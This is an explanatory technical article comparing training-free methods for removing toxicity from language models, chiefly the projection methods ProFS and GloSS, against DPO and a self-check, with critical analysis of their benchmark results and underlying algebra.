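where B\* is B after centring, F stacks the f of every pair and G stacks the noise. If G were zero, SVD would recover the centred toxic subspace exactly.

The context cancels fully only if both sentences in a pair share all of it, but the real pairs often start with the same words and then move to different subjects. In one example, the harmless text is about a gang going to a family farm in Minnesota, while its partner is praise for some episodes of a show. The word lists confirm that some context remains, because there are still directions for globalization and disclaimers.

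The method works only if the frequent-word part points the same way in toxic and non-toxic text. This assumption looks safe, since the average states for the two kinds of text were almost parallel in every layer of GPT-2 medium.

The model also assumes that toxicity is linear, so the toxic part of every sentence is a combination of the same few directions, whether the sentence is a string of swear words or a politely phrased slur. And it assumes that non-toxic sentences have no toxic part.

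With noise, the recovered subspace is only approximate. The researchers bound the error by

‖P − P\*‖ ≤ Cₖ‖G‖ / σₖ

where P\* projects onto the true centred toxic subspace, Cₖ is a constant, and σₖ is the k-th singular value of F(B\*)ᵀ, which measures the strength of the weakest toxic direction. The norm ‖·‖ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. For two subspaces with the same number of directions, the left-hand side is 0 if they coincide and 1 if one of them misses a direction of the other entirely.

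In the simplest case, with one toxic direction and independent random noise in every entry, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√D, where N is the number of pairs and D is the length of a state. For GPT-2 medium, D is 1,024, so the sum is 0.17 with 50 pairs and 0.08 with 500. It can't fall below 0.03 however many pairs there are.

The bound becomes useless if k is larger than the true number of toxic directions, because σₖ is then zero. It is also weak in any layer where the toxic part is small. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument against finding a separate subspace for each layer.

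### A precursor that edited embeddings

Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, had already projected toxicity out of a language model's sentence embeddings, rather than its weights. They used BERT, a Google model that turns text into vectors for tasks such as classification. Their sentence pairs were better matched. They used a classifier to find the word whose removal most reduced a toxic sentence's estimated toxicity, replaced it with a blank, and repeated this until the estimated probability of toxicity fell below 0.25. The two sentences in each pair therefore differed only in the blanked words, which is much closer to the shared context that the factor model assumes.

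They kept seven directions, chosen partly by a rule and partly by trial and error. A second classifier, applied to BERT's embeddings, flagged 867 of 1,000 toxic Wikipedia comments before the projection and 14 after it. Directions learned from one collection mostly worked on another. With directions from Civil Comments, the classifier flagged one of the Wikipedia comments, but with those from RealToxicityPrompts it still flagged 170.

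The classifier was trained on unedited embeddings, and after the projection it labeled almost everything non-toxic. The edit may have only moved every embedding to the harmless side of the classifier's boundary, without erasing the difference between toxic and harmless comments. The researchers generated no text, because turning embeddings back into words would have made the effect of the projection harder to isolate. The experiment therefore did not show whether deleting a subspace makes a model write less toxic text.

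### How much toxicity ProFS removes

Uppaal and colleagues tested this on five models, using the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts. They compared ProFS using 500 pairs with DPO using 2,000. The table gives averages over three runs. Ability is the mean score on the seven multiple-choice benchmarks, which they didn't use for GPT-2.

| Model | Toxicity, unedited | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity, unedited | ProFS | Ability, unedited | ProFS |
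|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.0% | 36.4% | 26.8% | 29.7 | 32.5 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 7.5 | 8.0 | 64.2 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned for chat | 33.5% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 8.2 | 8.8 | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.5% | 45.3% | 43.5% | 14.7 | 13.8 | 51.6 | 51.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | 45.3% | 43.7% | 37.4% | 13.2 | 14.5 | 51.9 | 52.5 |

ProFS removed more toxicity than DPO from every model except the chat version of Mistral. Duan and colleagues, who propose a rival method, also found that ProFS substantially outperformed DPO.

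The result on GPT-2 medium is by far the best. In relative terms, toxicity fell by 28% on Mistral-7B, 22% on its chat version, 18% on GPT-J and 6% on OPT. Most of the larger models' toxicity on these prompts remained, even with ten directions deleted instead of two. The scores may also cover only the first ten tokens of each continuation, as they do in Duan and colleagues' tests, which are modeled on those of ProFS. If so, they could miss abuse that appears later.

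Perplexity rose by 7% to 10% on four of the models. Ilharco and colleagues allowed an increase of only about 3% when they tuned negation on GPT-2 Large, but the toxicity tests are too different to show which method gives the better trade-off. On OPT, perplexity fell by about 6%, which is surprising because the edit only removes directions from the weights.

Average ability barely changed after the edit. For Mistral-7B, the paper reports an average score of 63.59, but the seven scores it lists average 63.18, so the loss is about one point instead of 0.6. Most of the loss comes from three tests. The score on WinoGrande, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, fell from 74.0 to 71.0. RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 67.2 to 64.6. BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 83.8 to 81.8. Each drop is small enough that chance could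 explain a good part of it, and GPT-J's score on a school science test rose by 3.6 points after the same kind of edit.

### Comparison with methods that act during generation

Uppaal and colleagues also compared ProFS on GPT-2 medium with DExperts, which subtracts an anti-expert's scores at every token, and with Toxification Reversal. Toxification Reversal runs the model twice, first to find toxic directions in the outputs of the attention heads and then to steer the model away from them. In this comparison, perplexity measures how well the larger GPT-2 XL predicts the generated text.

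| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.0% | 18.5 |
| DPO | 36.3% | 19.0 |
| Toxification Reversal | 27.9% | 18.7 |
| ProFS | 26.8% | 19.0 |
| DExperts | 13.9% | 26.4 |

DExperts left about half as much toxicity as ProFS but produced clearly less fluent text. ProFS and Toxification Reversal did about equally well, since the one-point gap between them is close to the variation between runs of ProFS. Unlike ProFS, DExperts and Toxification Reversal slow down generation. Toxification Reversal works on attention and ProFS on the feed-forward blocks, so the two might remove more toxicity together, but the comparison didn't test them in combination.

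### Preferences other than toxicity

The algorithm works with any set of paired texts. Uppaal and colleagues applied it to Mistral-7B using 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a dataset about helpful and harmless answers in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred ones. GPT-4o mini preferred the edited model's answers to the original's 78.2% of the time. DPO, trained on the same number of pairs, won 74.1% of its comparisons. With 500 test questions, the 4.1-point gap could be due to chance.

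A second test used the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset to cover 19 kinds of harm. The edited model's win rate ranged from 56% for mental manipulation to 88% for cybersecurity, and was 70% for insults. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 questions per category. With so few questions, the 56% for manipulation could be due to chance.

The win rates partly reflect the judge's preference for refusals. When asked how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, the original model warned against it but then began listing steps, while the edited model answered that you can't. When asked how to build a fake banking website, the edited model gave the same answer four times, adding a little each time, and finally predicted that the user would probably succeed but get caught. The judge preferred this to the original model's off-topic but coherent explanation of web encryption.

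### Why centring and the choice of layers matter

When Uppaal and colleagues skipped centring on GPT-2 medium, toxicity fell to 9.9%, compared with 26.8% for the full method. This lower score means little, because perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and the text became incoherent. The edited model continued "Bloody Sunday" with fragments of computer code and described the quick brown fox as an urchin with a made-up Latin name.

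The edit deleted two directions in both versions. Without centring, one of them was probably close to μ, the direction associated with commas and "the". Removing one wrong direction out of 1,024 can therefore ruin a model. The paper treats μ as the leading direction of the uncentred differences, but the appendix it cites shows only that μ matches the leading direction of the non-toxic states themselves. The breakdown of the text is better evidence that frequent words also dominate the differences.

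The researchers also varied which of the model's 24 layers they edited.

| Layers edited | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |

Editing the lowest ten layers made the model much more toxic, and editing all 24 cancelled the benefit of editing the top ones. The usual explanation is that lower layers handle spelling, grammar and other surface features, so the directions found there have little to do with toxicity, and every later layer receives the damaged output.

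The researchers conclude that editing the highest layers gives the best balance, but the results in the table don't establish this. Editing layers 10–20 removed 16 points of toxicity and raised perplexity by 0.7. Editing layers 15–24 instead removed another five points but added 2.1 to perplexity, a much worse trade-off. Anyone who cares about fluency might prefer the middle layers.

The paper's main text gives layer 11 as the first edited layer of GPT-2 medium, but an appendix gives layer 15. The main reported scores are identical to the table's scores for layers 15–24, so they probably come from editing those layers.

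### How projection differs from negation

Negation changes the weights by −λτ, where τ is the toxic task vector. Projection changes each value matrix by

(I − P)W − W = −PW

The change depends on the matrix itself, because projection removes only the component each value vector already has along the toxic directions. It therefore never makes a vector longer, and repeating it has no further effect. Negation has no such limit, because a larger λ always moves the weights further from their original values.

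ProFS always subtracts exactly PW from the weights. It has no scaling factor λ, so it can't subtract ½PW, which would halve the toxic part of each value vector, or 2PW, which would reverse it. Changing k adds or removes whole directions.

If V is the matrix with columns v₁ to vₖ, then P = VVᵀ and the change to W is −V(VᵀW). This is a product of two thin matrices, so a ProFS edit has the same low-rank form as a LoRA adapter, but it is computed without training. In GPT-2 medium, its rank is 2.

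Projection also removes both positive and negative components along an axis. In the three-number example, it removed the 5 from the value vector that promoted insults and the −4 from the one that discouraged them. The edited block therefore can't push the state towards toxicity or away from it.

It makes sense to treat an axis as a whole because each value vector's effect depends on the sign of its coefficient. Duan and colleagues found that some vectors that looked harmless decoded to swear words with the sign reversed, so suppressing only the vectors that look toxic misses these. When they switched off the 500 most toxic-looking value vectors, the toxicity score fell by only 0.08 on GPT-2 medium and 0.04 on a small Qwen3 model. But 500 is only about half a per cent of the value vectors in GPT-2 medium, so while the test shows that toxicity is spread out, it doesn't rule out that removing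 vectors could work.

Removing a direction sets every text's value along it to zero, which isn't always the harmless value. Suppose harmless texts usually have −5 along some direction and toxic ones −2. Removing that direction gives both 0, which is further towards the toxic end than either. In the BERT experiments, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji removed only their fifth component from the embeddings of 2,000 Wikipedia comments, half of them toxic. The classifier then flagged 1,978 as toxic, compared with 1,001 before the edit. The same effect might help explain why editing GPT-2's lowest layers raised its toxicity.

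ProFS also does not depend on which end of an axis is toxic. A direction v and its opposite −v give the same matrix vvᵀ, so swapping all the toxic and non-toxic labels would leave the edit almost unchanged. Mislabelled pairs have little effect on the edit for the same reason. Negation does depend on which end is toxic. Projection reduces toxicity only if the edited blocks, on balance, were pushing the text towards the toxic end. Likewise, on HH-Golden, an edit that treated the rejected answers as preferred should have scored nearly the same win rate.

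ProFS doesn't stop attention or the unedited layers from adding to the toxic directions. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Llama model, the feed-forward block's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the layer's total output, which also includes the attention output and the state passed up from the previous layer.

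## Is there one toxic subspace for the whole model or one for each layer?

ProFS finds a separate set of toxic directions at every layer it edits. In May 2025, Duan and colleagues argued that the layers share one toxic subspace, and they developed the argument further in a January 2026 revision. Their method, GloSS, pools candidate directions from all layers, keeps the ones that look toxic, and projects those same few directions out of many layers. In their tests, GloSS removed more toxicity than ProFS and usually did less damage. But most of that advantage seems to come from the list of bad words GloSS uses to choose directions, not from sharing them between layers.

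### The case against single toxic vectors

An older idea is that toxicity sits in particular value vectors. Duan and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and ranked value vectors by how closely they pointed in the probe's direction. Multiplying the coefficients of the top vectors by ten quickly made the output more toxic. But switching off the top 500 reduced toxicity only slightly in GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B.

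Their explanation is that the remaining vectors can rebuild what the missing ones supplied. This is possible, since each layer of GPT-2 medium has 4,096 value vectors of only 1,024 numbers each, and those that remain can add up to almost any direction. But the same is true of harmless directions, and it doesn't show that the model actually rebuilds the toxic ones.

In a second experiment, Duan and colleagues set the sign of every coefficient in GPT-2 so that each value vector pushed towards the probe's toxic direction, and the toxicity score stayed close to 1. When they reversed all the signs, it fell to nearly 0. They give no perplexity for either run, and a model whose value vectors all push the same way probably isn't producing normal text. Still, the result fits the view that toxicity depends on the sum of many contributions, which favours projection over removing single vectors.

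### The case against a subspace for each layer

Duan and colleagues tested ProFS's approach by using 500 sentence pairs to find the leading direction at each layer, then looking up the tokens that best matched it. Layer numbers below start at 0.

| Model | Layer | Best-matching tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0 | "Painter", "proper", "favour" |
| | 3 | Sexual slang, "kittens" |
| | 14 | Swear words |
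| | 22 | Single letters |
| | 23 | "and", "the", "a" |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 | "selected", "message" |
| | 7 | "kidding", "stuff", obscenities |
| | 12 | "ratified", "municip", "internation" |
| | 21 | Swear words, "kinda", "gotta" |
| | 27 | "Conference", "Broadcasting", "Historic" |

They conclude that only the middle layers give toxic directions and that elsewhere the toxic signal is too weak to stand out from the noise, but not every layer fits this pattern. Obscenities already appear at layer 3 of GPT-2, while layer 12 of Qwen3, close to the middle of its 28 layers, gives bureaucratic vocabulary.

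Some of the apparent failures may be successes, because SVD finds an axis but picks its sign arbitrarily, so the best-matching tokens could come from either end. "Ratified" and "municip" could be the polite end of an axis with swear words at the other. Projection would delete that axis whichever sign SVD picked. Looking up the tokens that match worst would show whether the other end is toxic.

The test also provides little evidence about the lower layers, because ProFS doesn't edit them. The last layers are a more serious problem, because ProFS does edit them and their leading directions in GPT-2 seem to correspond to letters and common words.

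### Do the layers share toxic directions?

Duan and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence. For the first, they averaged the model's activations on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences at an early layer and a late layer. They then took a toxic direction from a middle layer, multiplied it by 100, added it to each average, and decoded the results into tokens. The best-matching tokens changed from ordinary words to swear words at both layers.

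This result was almost guaranteed. If E is the matrix of stored token vectors, x the average activation and d the toxic direction, the decoded scores are

E(x + 100d) = Ex + 100Ed

The second term is the same whichever layer x comes from. Since d already decodes to swear words, adding enough of it will push them to the top of any list. The model never processes the shifted activation, so the experiment can't show how an early layer would use it. A better test would be to add the direction while the model is running and check whether its text becomes toxic.

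The second, stronger piece of evidence is that some directions from different layers are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities close to 1. In GPT-2, Duan and colleagues found this among the five directions that decode to the most bad words, which came from layers 14, 15, 18, 20 and 21. Similarities this high probably reflect more than selection, although choosing directions that decode to the same words does favour ones that point the same way. They support a direction shared by the middle and upper layers, but not the 2025 paper's claim that it is shared by "all layers". Other toxic directions were less alike, which is why GloSS looks for a subspace instead of a single direction.

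### How GloSS works

1. At each layer, find the leading k directions as ProFS does, but from the feed-forward block's outputs.
2. Give each direction a score, which is the share of its m best-matching tokens that appear on a list of bad words.
3. Keep every direction whose score is above μ + ασ, where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and α sets how strict the cut-off is.
4. Apply principal component analysis to the directions that remain, and keep just enough components to cover a share η of their variance.
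5. Project those components out of the value matrices from a chosen layer upwards.

Suppose there are ten candidate directions, of which eight score 0 and two score 0.5. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.2. With α = 1 the cut-off is 0.3, so both high-scoring directions survive. With α = 2 the cut-off is 0.5, and neither is above it.

In the 2026 experiments, α was 1 or 2 and η was 0.75 or 0.80. The resulting subspaces had between 5 directions (GPT-J) and 14 (Qwen3-14B), less than half a per cent of each model's dimensions. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that toxicity is concentrated in a few directions, but the number of directions also depends on α and η. The 2025 paper used 45 directions for Mistral-7B.

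Reimplementing step 4 can go wrong because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average vector first. If the directions are nearly parallel, the average is what they share. For example, the average of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) is (1, 0). Subtracting it leaves only the difference between them, so the first component would be (0, 1), and the projection would remove that instead of the shared direction. Duan and colleagues don't specify whether they subtract the average. Applying SVD directly, without subtracting it, avoids the problem.

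The arbitrary signs also matter in step 2. A toxic axis would score zero if its swear words happened to lie at the negative end, and the published algorithm does not check for this.

### What the word list selects

The list comes from Gehman and colleagues and steers GloSS towards explicit language. A direction that helps the model write threats or stereotypes in ordinary words would score zero, and GloSS would discard it. Duan and colleagues say a classifier or a measure of implicit bias could replace the list, but they test neither. Their main test is unlikely to show that GloSS misses such directions, because Detoxify also reacts strongly to swear words.

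The list can also select components that cover more than abuse. In Qwen3-14B, the first component decodes to "sexual", "sexually" and words for pornography, so the edit weakens sex as a topic as well as sexual abuse. One of the prompts is a news report that breaks off as a woman describes where a man put his hand. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B continued with a sexual assault. After the edit, the model described a theft instead, in which the man put his hand into her bag and went through her wallet. Detoxify's score fell from 0.879 to 0.121.

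### Results on newer models

Duan and colleagues used the challenge subset of RealToxicityPrompts and about 1,500 English prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts, a 2024 collection in 17 languages. They used Detoxify to score the toxicity of the first ten tokens of each continuation. They measured fluency as the entropy of the word pairs and triples in the generated text, so repetitive text gets a low score.

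| Model | Method | RealToxicity-Prompts | PolygloToxicity-Prompts | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.452 | 0.614 | 10.60 | 5.41 |
| | DPO | 0.392 | 0.376 | 11.28 | 5.41 |
| | ProFS | 0.317 | 0.388 | 12.47 | 5.25 |
| | GloSS | 0.253 | 0.134 | 11.38 | 5.35 |
| | Self-check | 0.243 | 0.142 | 10.62 | 5.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 0.469 | 0.552 | 9.67 | 5.59 |
| | DPO | 0.292 | 0.372 | 9.92 | 5.35 |
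| | ProFS | 0.227 | 0.273 | 10.75 | 4.72 |
| | GloSS | 0.214 | 0.242 | 10.14 | 5.42 |
| | Self-check | 0.242 | 0.225 | 9.66 | 5.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 0.427 | 0.643 | 9.71 | 5.44 |
| | DPO | 0.275 | 0.293 | 10.71 | 5.28 |
| | ProFS | 0.296 | 0.183 | 11.59 | 4.24 |
| | GloSS | 0.245 | 0.161 | 11.16 | 5.17 |
| | Self-check | 0.248 | 0.175 | 9.71 | 5.44 |
| Gemma2-9B | None | 0.424 | 0.459 | 15.76 | 5.40 |
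| | DPO | 0.291 | 0.256 | 15.16 | 5.21 |
| | ProFS | 0.231 | 0.268 | 18.76 | 4.22 |
| | GloSS | 0.228 | 0.215 | 17.37 | 4.94 |
| | Self-check | 0.276 | 0.285 | 15.87 | 5.40 |

GloSS had lower toxicity than ProFS and DPO in every comparison. On RealToxicityPrompts, its lead over ProFS is clear for Qwen3-8B and Llama, but tiny for Qwen3-14B (0.013) and Gemma (0.003). The results have no error bars, and when Uppaal and colleagues repeated ProFS on GPT-2 medium, its score varied by about 0.009 between runs. The difference in fluency is more convincing. On Llama and Gemma, both methods edited the same layers and GloSS deleted fewer directions, yet ProFS made the text much more repetitive.

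GloSS also has drawbacks. In response to one prompt, the edited Qwen3-8B wrote four times that it wasn't interested in your business, and Detoxify gave this response a toxicity score of 0.012. On Qwen3-14B, perplexity rose by only 5%, but a measure of how closely the model's text matched Wikipedia articles on the same subjects fell from 0.486 to 0.378.

### A second look at ProFS

ProFS did worse in these tests than in its developers' own. Uppaal and colleagues found that perplexity rose by at most 10%, while in the 2026 tests it rose by 11% to 24% on the five newer models. GPT-J is the most useful comparison because both groups report the same toxicity and perplexity for it after the edit. Uppaal and colleagues found that its average score on ability tests rose slightly, while Duan and colleagues found that its fluency fell from 5.10 to 4.33. Both results could be right, because the ability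 tests were multiple-choice and didn't measure how well the model writes.

Duan and colleagues were testing ProFS as a rival to their own method, and another group might have tuned it better. They also don't seem to have rerun it on every model, because their ProFS figures for the four models in the 2025 paper match the published ones to the last digit.

### Is it the sharing or the word list?

Two ablations help explain why GloSS works. In one, Duan and colleagues skipped the ranking by bad words but still combined the layers' directions into one subspace. In the other, they deleted random directions perpendicular to the toxic subspace. The table gives toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, with perplexity in brackets.

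| Model | ProFS | GloSS without ranking | GloSS | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.277 (14.7) | 0.283 (14.3) | 0.262 (14.0) | 0.473 (14.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.317 (12.5) | 0.298 (15.2) | 0.253 (11.4) | 0.462 (13.8) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.227 (10.8) | 0.248 (10.4) | 0.214 (10.1) | 0.473 (10.3) |
| GPT-J | 0.374 (14.5) | 0.304 (14.6) | 0.283 (14.3) | 0.458 (14.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.296 (11.6) | 0.305 (12.5) | 0.245 (11.2) | 0.413 (12.6) |
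| Gemma2-9B | 0.231 (18.8) | 0.267 (17.7) | 0.228 (17.4) | 0.414 (17.6) |

Deleting random directions left toxicity almost unchanged, so the choice of directions matters. Deleting them also raised Qwen3-8B's perplexity by 30%, a surprisingly large increase for removing only eight of 4,096 directions.

Without the ranking, the shared subspace did worse than ProFS on four of the six models. Adding the word list improved the result on all six. So sharing directions between layers doesn't reliably reduce toxicity by itself, though it may help fluency, which was higher than ProFS's on four models even without the ranking. The comparison is imperfect because the unranked version may have deleted a different number of directions. The missing experiment is to give ProFS the same word list and use it to filter each layer's directions separately. If that worked as well as GloSS, there would be little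 reason to believe in a single subspace.

The effect of editing different layers is another reason to doubt that the whole model has one toxic subspace. When Duan and colleagues projected the shared subspace out of Mistral-7B from layer 3 upwards, perplexity was 9.7, compared with 7.5 for the unedited model. Starting from layer 2 raised it to 231.7. Removing these directions from layer 2 should have done little harm if they carried only toxicity there, so the early layers evidently use them for something else.

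### A simple self-check does about as well

The self-check in the results table has the model judge its own output, without editing the model. If the output seems harmful, the model tries again up to three times and then declines to answer. The self-check had lower toxicity than GloSS on RealToxicityPrompts with Qwen3-8B and on PolygloToxicityPrompts with Qwen3-14B, and slightly higher toxicity on both sets with Llama. GloSS was clearly better on both sets only with Gemma.

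The self-check leaves perplexity and fluency nearly unchanged because the weights stay the same. However, it needs extra computation for every answer and may score well partly by refusing to answer. It also works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it, whereas a weight edit stays in place when other people download the model.

### Replications and related edits

No independent group seems to have replicated GloSS, and some details in the papers make replication desirable. The decoded tokens that the 2025 paper lists for OPT and Mistral reappear word for word in the 2026 paper under Llama and Gemma, which is almost certainly a copying error. The toxicity reported for DPO on GPT-J changed from 0.437 to 0.367 between the papers, while its perplexity stayed at 13.96. Some sample texts are also odd. For example, with five directions removed, GPT-J, a 2021 model without chat training,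 responded to an insulting prompt by calling for calm and respectful discussion.

The broadest recent comparison, *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the question because it describes ProFS but doesn't test weight edits. It does test a related method that projects activations while the model runs. The bias-reducing version of that method lowered the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's answers from 7.5 to 1.0 out of 10 and its refusal rate on harmful requests from 90.5% to 7%. Si and colleagues conclude that the method needs new settings for each model. GloSS also has several settings, so it may have the same weakness.

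Another approach is to remove toxicity only at the end of the model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, had models continue 2,000 prompts and marked a token as toxic if removing it made a classifier's score drop enough. For each marked token, they computed the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final hidden state h. They then applied SVD to these gradients and replaced h with

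h − βPh

where P projects onto the leading directions and β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. GloSS, like ProFS, has no such control. The gradient is simply the toxic token's stored vector minus a probability-weighted average of all the stored vectors. The leading directions therefore mostly describe the toxic words that the model tends to write, much as GloSS's word list does.

This cut toxicity by 38% on Mistral-7B, compared with 36% for GloSS and 28% for ProFS. The comparison is rough because Singh and colleagues scored 20 tokens of each continuation instead of 10. They apply the projection during generation, but multiplying the output matrix by I − βP would build it into the weights. Every prediction is computed from the final state, so the method can work whether or not the earlier layers share a toxic subspace.

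Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, edited individual weights instead of looking for a subspace. They ran 25 questions about gender through a model, once with an instruction to be sexist and once with an instruction to be fair. In each weight matrix, they then shrank, deleted or reversed the 4% of weights that were large and had inputs much more active under the sexist instruction. Across five chat models, the edit reduced the average share of sexist answers to sexist instructions from 57.9% to 24.3%. A prompt asking for fairness reduced it to 30.2% without the edit, and the two together reduced it to 11.9%.

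## How much data does the edit need compared with preference tuning?

Projection needs less data than preference tuning. On GPT-2 medium, ProFS achieved most of its toxicity reduction with 50 sentence pairs, while DPO needed several hundred to have a clear effect. But DPO trained on thousands of pairs has reduced toxicity more than ProFS has, so it may work better when enough data is available.

### The sample curve

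Uppaal and colleagues ran both methods on growing numbers of pairs. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Pairs | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS | Perplexity, DPO | Perplexity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 48.0% | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 47.9% (4.2) | 40.7% (4.1) | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 47.7% (4.1) | 42.6% (6.8) | 29.7 | 31.2 |
| 20 | 47.5% (4.0) | 38.7% (4.7) | 29.7 | 32.0 |
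| 50 | 47.4% (3.3) | 30.6% (3.5) | 29.8 | 31.4 |
| 100 | 46.1% (2.7) | 28.6% (3.3) | 29.7 | 32.4 |
| 500 | 37.6% (1.0) | 26.8% (0.9) | 29.8 | 32.5 |
| 1,000 | 37.6% (0.5) | 26.6% (0.7) | 29.8 | 32.3 |
| 2,000 | 36.4% (0.6) | – | 29.9 | – |

The paper says that five pairs are enough to reduce toxicity. Average toxicity did fall by seven points, but the runs varied a lot and ten pairs did worse than five, so the drop could be partly luck. The effect is much clearer with 50 pairs, where ProFS lowers toxicity by 17 points. It lowers toxicity by 21 points with 500 pairs, and using 1,000 makes almost no further difference.

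With five pairs, ProFS had already caused about half of its eventual rise in perplexity but only a third of its eventual drop in toxicity. This may be because directions estimated from so few pairs are partly noise, and the edit deletes two whole directions however poorly they are estimated.

In an online summary of the work, Uppaal and colleagues say ProFS needs about a quarter as many preference pairs as DPO for the same reduction in toxicity. The saving may be bigger, since their curve shows ProFS with 50 pairs beating DPO with 2,000, but that result depends on how well they trained DPO.

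### Did DPO get a fair chance?

The perplexity results give reason to doubt this comparison. DPO on 2,000 pairs raised perplexity by only 0.2 points, while ProFS raised it by 2.8, so DPO might have removed more toxicity with more aggressive training.

The DPO runs used the default settings from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), including a very low learning rate and batches of four pairs. One pass through 500 pairs gives 125 updates to the weights, and one pass through five pairs gives two. DPO's flat results at small sample sizes may therefore reflect too few updates as well as too few pairs. A higher learning rate or more passes might get better results from the same 50 pairs, but the paper comparing DPO with the edit reports no such test.

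Lee and colleagues created the collection of 24,576 pairs that both methods drew from. Their own DPO run on GPT-2 medium stopped improving only after about 6,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues trained on the full collection for up to five passes, with a learning rate ten times higher. Both teams reduced toxicity more than ProFS did.

| Experiment on GPT-2 medium | Pairs | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Relative drop | Rise in perplexity |
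|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProFS, Uppaal and colleagues | 500 | 0.480 | 0.268 | 44% | 9% |
| DPO, Uppaal and colleagues | 2,000 | 0.480 | 0.364 | 24% | 1% |
| DPO, Lee and colleagues | about 6,000 | 0.453 | 0.208 | 54% | 8% |
| DPO, Yang and colleagues | 24,576 | 0.545 | 0.210 | 61% | 7% |

In the two larger DPO runs, perplexity rose by nearly as much as it did with ProFS, and toxicity fell further than with ProFS. The comparison is rough. Lee and colleagues scored toxicity with Perspective API, while the other two groups used Detoxify. Yang and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token when generating text, and Uppaal and colleagues don't specify their method. The groups must also have calculated perplexity differently, because the unedited model scores 29.7 in one paper and about 22 in the other two. These differences could account for some of the gap between 44% and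 54%.

The results support a narrower claim than the ProFS paper makes. ProFS does much better than DPO with default settings when there are only a few dozen or a few hundred pairs. But a well-trained DPO run probably removes more toxicity with thousands of pairs, and extra data is unlikely to help ProFS catch up because its results have already levelled off at 500 pairs.

On Mistral-7B, the choice between DPO and ProFS is less clear. Yang and colleagues' DPO run reduced toxicity from 0.507 to 0.191 (0.221 in an appendix), a much larger relative drop than ProFS achieved, but it raised perplexity by about 28%, compared with 7% for ProFS.

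### Why wrong labels hardly matter

People often disagree about which of two texts is worse, so preference data usually contains mistakes. Uppaal and colleagues imitated these mistakes by swapping the toxic and non-toxic labels in a growing share of 500 pairs.

| Pairs with swapped labels | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 42.1% | 26.5% |
| 20% | 44.6% | 26.7% |
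| 30% | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| 40% | 48.0% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 51.4% | 28.2% |

Swapping the labels in one pair in ten reduced DPO's benefit by more than 40%. With half the pairs swapped, the labels carry no information about which text is better, and DPO left the model slightly more toxic than before. The swaps hardly changed the results of ProFS.

The explanation is in the algebra. Each row of the difference matrix T is a toxic state minus its non-toxic partner, so swapping the labels reverses the row's sign. The directions that SVD returns depend only on TᵀT, which is a sum with one term per row:

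TᵀT = t₁ᵀt₁ + t₂ᵀt₂ + … + t_Nᵀt_N

Replacing a row t with −t does not change its term, since (−t)ᵀ(−t) = tᵀt. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), where the first number measures toxicity and the second measures topic.

| | Correct labels | Second pair swapped |
|---|---|---|
| First row | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Second row | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) |
| TᵀT | (18, 0), (0, 2) | (18, 0), (0, 2) |
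| Leading direction from SVD | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Average of the rows | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |

SVD finds the toxic direction even when the labels in some pairs are swapped. The average over pairs points along that direction only when the labels are correct, because swapping makes the toxic parts cancel and leaves the topic direction. DPO's gradient also averages over pairs, so it is vulnerable to the same problem.

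This proof treats the centring vector μ as fixed, but μ is the average of the states labelled non-toxic, so a swap changes it. In the earlier example with three numbers, swapping the first pair moves μ from (10, 0, 0) to (12, 1, 0). The edit then deletes a direction about five degrees away from the correct one. The effect should be smaller in GPT-2 medium, where the average toxic and non-toxic states are almost parallel. The slight rise to 28.2% could come from the change in μ or from chance.

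ProFS can ignore the labels because it relies on the two texts in a pair differing mainly in toxicity. If neither text is toxic, the pair adds a row about topic or style, and relabelling can't fix that. The data contains such pairs, including one whose supposedly toxic text only describes netball associations pulling out of a competition. ProFS works despite some pairs like this, but the experiment didn't vary how many there were, so it doesn't show how badly matched pairs affect performance.

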